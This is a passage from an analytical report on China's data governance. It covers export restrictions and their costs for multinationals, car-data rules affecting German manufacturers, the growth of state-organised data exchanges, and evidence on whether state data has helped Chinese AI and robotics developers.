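Many multinationals responded to the export rules by splitting their computer systems into one for China and one for everywhere else. They pay twice for hosting, software and security, and the two systems may not exchange data well. MERICS reported in 2023 that many had also separated their Chinese human resources operations from their global ones. A personnel manager in Munich might be unable to look up an employee in Suzhou in the company's staff database. The 2024 exemption was aimed at this problem, but a company that has already built a second system may have little reason to dismantle it.

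Uncertainty also raises companies' costs. Kommerskollegium, citing the European Chamber of Commerce in China, reports that foreign companies typically store data locally by default because they can't tell which data counts as important. Counts of rejected applications don't include these cases. The practice also makes it hard to tell how much of the cost comes from the rules themselves and how much from companies' caution.

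Von Carnap went further in 2022 and blamed the burden of exporting data for the departure of American companies including Yahoo, Airbnb and Microsoft's LinkedIn. The data rules were probably only one reason, since LinkedIn had also come under pressure over censorship and the pandemic had badly damaged Airbnb's business in China.

Von Carnap and colleagues wrote that scientists in China were finding it harder to share genetic data with foreign partners, and that academic literature was becoming less accessible from abroad. They described exports of genetic information such as DNA as prohibited, but China's 2019 regulation on human genetic resources allows some transfers after official approval or filing. A research project can still fail while researchers wait for permission.

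### German carmakers

The restrictions that the 2024 relaxation left in place are clearest in the car industry. Modern cars film the road and record where they go, and manufacturers need this data to develop automated driving. Special rules for car data have been in force since 1 October 2021. Rödl & Partner's *Data protection in China* (2022) pointed out that they affect German manufacturers and suppliers with Chinese operations.

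The 2021 rules define important data more precisely than the general laws do. Important data includes traffic data from around military sites and government offices, the operating data of charging networks, and video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Companies must store this data in China and pass a security assessment before they export it. Officials may then spot-check the exports, and the company must cooperate and show them the data in readable form. This access is for a limited regulatory purpose and is narrower than what the police powers in the Data Security Law allow.

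Von Carnap and colleagues wrote that the car rules require local storage and export permission for personal information as well as important data. Their endnote cites the draft, which did require this, but the final version applies the storage duty to important data and leaves other personal information to the general laws. The difference may be small for a large manufacturer, because the car rules also count personal information on more than 100,000 people as important data. If the furniture company in the example above sold cars, its 150,000 customer records would appear to need a full security assessment even after March 2024.

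BMW and Tesla set up local storage in China to comply with its data laws. German manufacturers also wanted to transfer data to Germany, and European executives, including Volkswagen's China chief, complained about the restrictions, The Edge Malaysia reported. In April 2024, Germany and China signed a declaration on automated and connected driving. Berlin hoped it would let carmakers transfer data from China to Germany, according to Reuters' *Germany, China sign joint declaration on car data sharing* (2024).

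Arcesati's *The Data Quagmire for German Carmakers in China* (6 May 2024) argued that the deal raised questions about privacy, security and Germany's industrial competitiveness. The storage rules cause the competitive problem. If road data can't leave China, a German company has to do more of its development there, with Chinese engineers and partners, and its engineers in Germany learn less from its largest foreign market. Closer cooperation on data could therefore help the companies while moving more of their know-how to China.

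Later events largely confirmed these doubts. In June 2024 the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, signed a memorandum with the head of the CAC on how to discuss data transfers. It caused a dispute in the German cabinet, and Wissing's ministry said it involved no concrete agreement on how transfers would work, according to heise online's *Agreement with China*. In April 2025 the German and Chinese car industry associations signed another memorandum with Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the industry, to promote common standards for data exchange. These make transfers technically easier, but they don't replace the CAC's approval.

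Tesla's cars had faced informal restrictions on driving and parking near sensitive sites in China. The company obtained a Chinese data security certification in 2024, according to *Smartphones on wheels* (2025), a report by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. Such certification can give a foreign carmaker's vehicles access to places that were off limits, but it doesn't let the company send data abroad. In October 2025 Chang wrote that Tesla still couldn't export its Chinese road data.

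Chinese authorities have since issued formal guidelines on exporting car data, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. The guidelines apply to businesses ranging from manufacturers and software suppliers to dealers and repair shops, and explain which exports need an assessment. *China Provides Clarity on Data Export*, published by All About Industries, welcomed the added certainty for German companies and saw no reason to panic, but warned that Beijing had gained another tool for disciplining individual firms.

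### Rules and talks since 2025

The general relaxation has lasted. The network data regulation in force since 1 January 2025 restated the requirements for security assessments, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It also confirmed the exemptions for contracts and staff management. Because the State Council issued the regulation, the CAC can't remove those exemptions on its own. Detailed rules for certification followed on 1 January 2026. They give companies in the middle tier, such as the furniture exporter, a clearer alternative to the standard contract. A certificate is valid for three years.

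MERICS was too cautious about how long the easing of data exports would last. Von Carnap and colleagues had expected the 2023 draft to make exports easier "at least temporarily", and MERICS had raised the possibility of a tactical truce. By 2026 the higher thresholds for personal information had become a settled part of the system. A mid-sized company that exports ordinary customer or staff data is clearly better off than it was in 2022.

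MERICS's caution about important data held up well. The approval requirement remains, and Kommerskollegium still found the term vague in 2026, even though the 2025 regulation had defined it. Kommerskollegium also described continuing costs from parallel systems and local storage. The Swedish report is only partly independent confirmation, since it cites MERICS's 2023 work on some of these costs and takes its evidence on companies' behaviour from the European Chamber's 2025 publications. Neither source shows how many companies have changed their systems since the relaxation.

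Diplomacy has done little to make exporting data easier. In 2024, after European companies complained about obstacles to exporting industrial data, the EU and China set up a Cross-Border Data Flow Communication Mechanism, which covers only non-personal data. The EU wants practical solutions for its companies, while the CAC describes the mechanism mainly as an exchange of policies and practices. Kommerskollegium has found no measurable improvement so far. The two sides haven't held their older dialogue on information technology since 2020.

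China has also applied to join two Pacific trade agreements with stronger commitments on open data flows, the CPTPP and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA). Von Carnap thought in 2022 that China's data laws would be an obstacle to joining DEPA, and many members of both agreements remain sceptical. RCEP, the Asian trade pact China has already joined, bans data localization in principle. But it lets each member make exceptions for its essential security interests, and other members can't challenge those exceptions.

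Kommerskollegium considers real convergence between the European and Chinese rules unlikely and instead recommends practical protection, including encryption for EU companies operating in China. Encryption can protect data that has to stay in China as long as the company can keep the keys outside the country, which Apple cannot.

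## Data markets and AI development, 2019–2026

While the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was restricting data exports, other parts of the government wanted more data to circulate within China. In October 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The party and the State Council issued a guideline on the subject in April 2020, so some accounts date the decision to that year. Officials thought data was wasted when ministries and companies kept it to themselves. A power company's billing records, for example, could help a bank decide which factories to lend to.

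### Why data is hard to sell

Any number of companies can use the same dataset without using it up, but the company that holds it can still lock everyone else out. Big internet companies do this to protect their lead over competitors, and Ant had the same reason to keep its credit records to itself. DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* (2022) pointed out that these big companies also dislike putting a price on their data, because antitrust officials could use that price to measure their market power.

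Buyers can't judge a dataset without looking at it, but once they have a copy they no longer need to pay for it. A dataset's value also depends on what the buyer wants it for. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023), a conference draft on China's data exchanges, gives the example of train journey records, which might be useless for training a military targeting system but crucial to a maker of railway equipment.

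The third difficulty is ownership. A shopping platform's records come partly from customers, partly from merchants and partly from the platform. China's Civil Code treats ownership as absolute and exclusive, which doesn't fit data that several parties can hold at the same time.

People often traded data illegally. Researchers at Peking University estimated that the black market in data would reach 150 billion yuan in 2021. A state-backed research centre put the revenue of China's data market that year at 81.5 billion yuan.

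### The first exchanges

Local governments tried to solve these problems with data exchanges, which are supervised marketplaces for data and data services. The Guiyang Big Data Exchange, usually counted as the first, opened in south-western China in April 2015 with national support, according to TMTPost's *China's State-owned Companies to Reshuffle the Deck of Data Trading*. It began under private control and had a target of 20 billion yuan in annual trade, but it traded less than 5 million yuan in 2020.

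More than 30 exchanges had followed by mid-2022. He and Arcesati called the early exchanges "empty shells". These introduced buyers to sellers for a commission but had no agreed way to establish rights, set prices, check security or settle disputes. The data on offer was often poor. In August 2021 TechNode's *Data for sale* (2021) found 20 kilobytes of company licence and penalty records on the Beijing exchange. An exchange in Shanxi province was selling phone pictures of the Chinese flag for training AI models. According to official figures, the exchanges handled only 2 percent of China's data trade that year.

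In 2021 the Guiyang exchange passed from private control to full state ownership. Beijing and Shanghai opened exchanges that year and Shenzhen followed in 2022, all under closer government guidance. State capital lets these exchanges run at a loss for some time. The Shanghai exchange describes itself as a quasi-public service that doesn't aim for profit.

### How a sale works

He and Arcesati describe a typical sale on the newer exchanges:

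1. The seller prepares the data to the exchange's requirements, for example by cleaning it, encrypting it or masking names.
2. The exchange or an outside firm, usually a law firm, checks security and compliance.
3. The exchange or an agency suggests a reference price, and the product is ready for listing once the seller agrees.
4. The listing describes the product, its possible uses and how to bid.
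5. The exchange checks the buyer's qualifications, monitors the transaction and confirms it.

In Shanghai the compliance check keeps out personally identifiable information, trade secrets and anything relevant to national security. The seller must also state what the buyer may do with the data.

Buyers can consult a dataset temporarily through a "federated query" instead of getting a copy. Privacy computing goes further by giving the buyer an answer without revealing the records behind it. For example, a bank could learn a loan applicant's total debt without seeing how much is owed to each lender. Privacy computing solves much of the copying problem, but DigiChina noted in 2022 that it takes a lot of computing power.

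One data product that people want is a Shenzhen power company's analysis of businesses' electricity use, bill payments and breaches of contract, which it sells through the city's data exchange. The Bank of Ningbo used this analysis when it approved a loan to an electronics manufacturer.

There is still no agreed way to price data. One senior price official wants raw datasets priced at roughly their production cost, and finished products priced according to the income the buyer expects from them. The Guiyang exchange lists prices for most products, while the Shenzhen exchange marks them "negotiable".

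### Industrial policy for data

In July 2022 Arcesati wrote for MERICS that China's approach was "best described as industrial policy for data". Chinese leaders regarded data hoarding as a market failure and thought the state should organise data trading itself. The EU, by contrast, saw itself as the regulator of a free data market. Arcesati expected that persuading companies to take part would be harder than building the data exchanges.

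Five months later, in December 2022, the Central Committee and the State Council issued the main policy, the "20 measures". ICAS, a Washington research institute on US-China relations, divides the measures into four pillars covering property rights, trading, revenue distribution and governance. The measures create separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, without settling who owns the data. For instance, a shopping platform could keep its sales records and let an analytics firm turn them into a forecast for sale.

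He and Arcesati thought that this approach had already increased trade, although they found the three rights poorly defined. They sometimes call the right to hold data "ownership", which is too strong. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff study for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, says that China still has no clear ownership rights in data. It compares the system with the one for urban land, which the state owns and leases out. The study expects that in the short run the money will go to companies that collect or process data, and the people described in the data will get nothing. He and Arcesati knew of one exception, a recruitment site that sold anonymised CVs on the Guiyang exchange and paid the jobseekers a share.

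### Protecting data and promoting its use

Several ministries and about 15 local administrations used to share responsibility for the data economy. This caused "chaos and inefficiency", He and Arcesati wrote. In March 2023 China decided to create the National Data Administration (NDA), which started work that October under the state planning agency. The NDA promotes the use and circulation of data, while the CAC remains in charge of security and data protection.

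The reform made the two agencies' roles clearer, but they still want different things from the same companies. The NDA wants large, detailed datasets on the market, and regulators are most likely to classify those same datasets as important data under the Data Security Law. The Shanghai exchange's 2023 guidelines require security assessments and a regulator's consent before anyone transfers important data. Personal information is even harder to trade because a seller generally needs consent from everyone in the dataset, and they can later withdraw it. Most exchanges therefore avoid personal information.

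He and Arcesati warned that an exchange could still sell personal information in public data without consent. But like von Carnap and colleagues, they wrongly assumed that the Personal Information Protection Law doesn't constrain state bodies.

They also asked whether the conflict between security and development would end in deadlock, which it has not. The NDA reported data transactions of 160 billion yuan in 2024, up 30 percent from 2023, according to Trivium China's *Annual data sales reach RMB 160 billion* (2025). But the USCC study found that uncertainty about ownership, public data and compliance still discouraged firms from taking part.

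The exchanges' contribution to this growth is less clear. According to the USCC study, their share of transactions rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024, including deals that companies only registered with an exchange. The study's trading figures for 2023 suggest a smaller role. Shenzhen traded 5 billion yuan, Guiyang and Beijing 2 billion each, and Shanghai 1.1 billion. Together, these make up about 8 percent of the national total implied by the NDA's growth rate. Including smaller exchanges would raise the share, and the figures are unreliable, but registered private deals probably explain part of the 20 percent.

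MERICS's *China Industries* (March 2025) reported a new target of more than 15 percent average annual growth for the data industry until 2029. It said that earlier reforms seemed to have had some positive results, but that the future of data exchanges was uncertain because of heavy state involvement, few private participants and doubtful profits.

These doubts were justified. The USCC study found many duplicate and low-quality datasets on local exchanges, and big private technology companies were still reluctant to share their data. Data also proved a weak basis for borrowing. Since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. By May 2026 they had issued 20 billion yuan of securities backed by data assets, but most of these securities relied on other income for repayment. Regulators stopped approving new ones in June, partly because local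 governments' financing companies were using them to get around borrowing limits.

### What MERICS said about training data

AI developers need training data, the examples from which a model learns, and state bodies hold a lot of it. In 2016 Premier Li Keqiang said that these bodies had more than 80 percent of China's information and data resources.

MERICS's early work on AI said little about access to training data. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (June 2021) argued that China's emerging privacy rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to use citizens' data. The report described how AI companies built surveillance tools for the police, but it didn't claim that the companies received training data in return. It discussed training data as a source of bias in medical AI, where unrepresentative examples can lead to worse results for some groups.

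He and Arcesati made the stronger claim in 2023, writing that many Chinese facial recognition companies had grown and innovated thanks to biometric data from the police, and citing earlier research on the industry. This is the clearest case in the MERICS work of state data helping Chinese AI. But the data came directly from the police, so the case is not evidence of whether data exchanges work.

In the summer of 2023 the CAC also partly relaxed its planned rules for generative AI, which MERICS discussed in a comment that August. In *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, Arcesati (2024) inferred that the aim was probably to support domestic developers in the competition with the United States. Lighter rules can reduce the cost of using data, but they don't make more data available.

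MERICS published a report on European–Chinese AI collaboration in November 2023, and Arcesati's 2024 brief gives some of the institute's findings on these ties. European investors took part in 3.7 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022. The Chinese government funded 60 percent of the jointly written papers that disclosed their funding. These figures show financial and research links, but not whether Chinese developers gained access to European training data.

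The brief, published in May 2024, covered four inputs for AI: hardware, talent, data and capital. Arcesati concluded that American export controls hit hardware hardest. The brief reported that Beijing's city government was selectively opening public datasets for model training. In return, the city expected strong companies to share computing power and technology with others. Arcesati didn't know whether the companies would do so, and the brief gives no example of a model that improved because of the city's data.

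Arcesati and He published the final version of their study of data exchanges, *Data Marketplaces and Governance*, in November 2024. The draft had already found that demand for AI training data was stimulating the market. The exchanges in Beijing and Shanxi had started to trade such data, and Beijing gave it priority because most of China's large-model companies were based there. This trading does not show that the data led to better models.

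The central government then tried to increase the supply. The NDA planned to launch a national platform on 1 March 2025 where government bodies could register their available public data. The state hoped AI companies would train on this data, according to Trivium China's *Can state data make China's AI industry more competitive?* (2025). In a March 2025 brief, MERICS forecast that Beijing's use of data would raise productivity in manufacturing and put pressure on European competitors, but the brief named no European company that had lost business as a result.

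MERICS followed with a report on AI self-reliance in July 2025 and one on robots in April 2026. The second, *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), covers a field where data is especially scarce. Language models can learn from huge amounts of existing text, but a robot also needs data on touch, space and movement. Companies can't easily share the data they have because robots' hardware and software are largely unstandardised.

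According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, the state helps startups through large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate training data. Leading companies also make their own data. AgiBot has built facilities where robots practise tasks, while Galbot and Unitree use simulation software from the American company Nvidia. China made about 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, but the report attributes much of this strength to the country's manufacturing base and electric-car supply chain. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said that humanoids in factories were still only half as efficient as people.

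### Has state-organised data helped Chinese AI?

The August 2026 USCC study gives a more optimistic account of China's data economy than MERICS does, describing it as "beginning to flourish". It argues that AI developers have largely exhausted the open web, so the valuable data is now inside companies, machines and institutions. China's data exchanges and industrial data programmes target this data. The study also counts China's many factories and robots as an advantage because they produce data that other countries may struggle to match.

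Despite their different tones, the two institutions both describe China's approach as industrial policy and find private companies hesitant to take part. The USCC study isn't fully independent evidence, since its table of exchanges is adapted from He and Arcesati's 2024 paper. The USCC also had a reason to stress what China might gain, because it was using the study to urge the US Congress to consider a national data strategy.

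The strongest figures are on the supply of data. The head of the National Data Administration (NDA) reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. Chinese governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, compared with 363,521 on the American government's site in August 2026. The NDA is working with 26 ministries to build more datasets, and Baidu's data-labelling centres employ thousands of people.

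A large dataset can still be useless. In 2023, 85 percent of the data on Chinese open-government platforms was incomplete. The NDA's "AI-Ready" standard is rightly based on whether a dataset measurably improves a model's performance, but the USCC study gives no results from it. Neither the study nor MERICS compares models trained with and without state-organised data.

The help that police data gave facial recognition companies is therefore still the best evidence of a benefit. In robotics, a benefit is plausible because useful data is scarce and startups can't easily collect enough of it alone. The case is weaker for large language models. Public datasets may have helped their developers, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much, and the private companies with some of the most valuable data still have good reasons not to share it.
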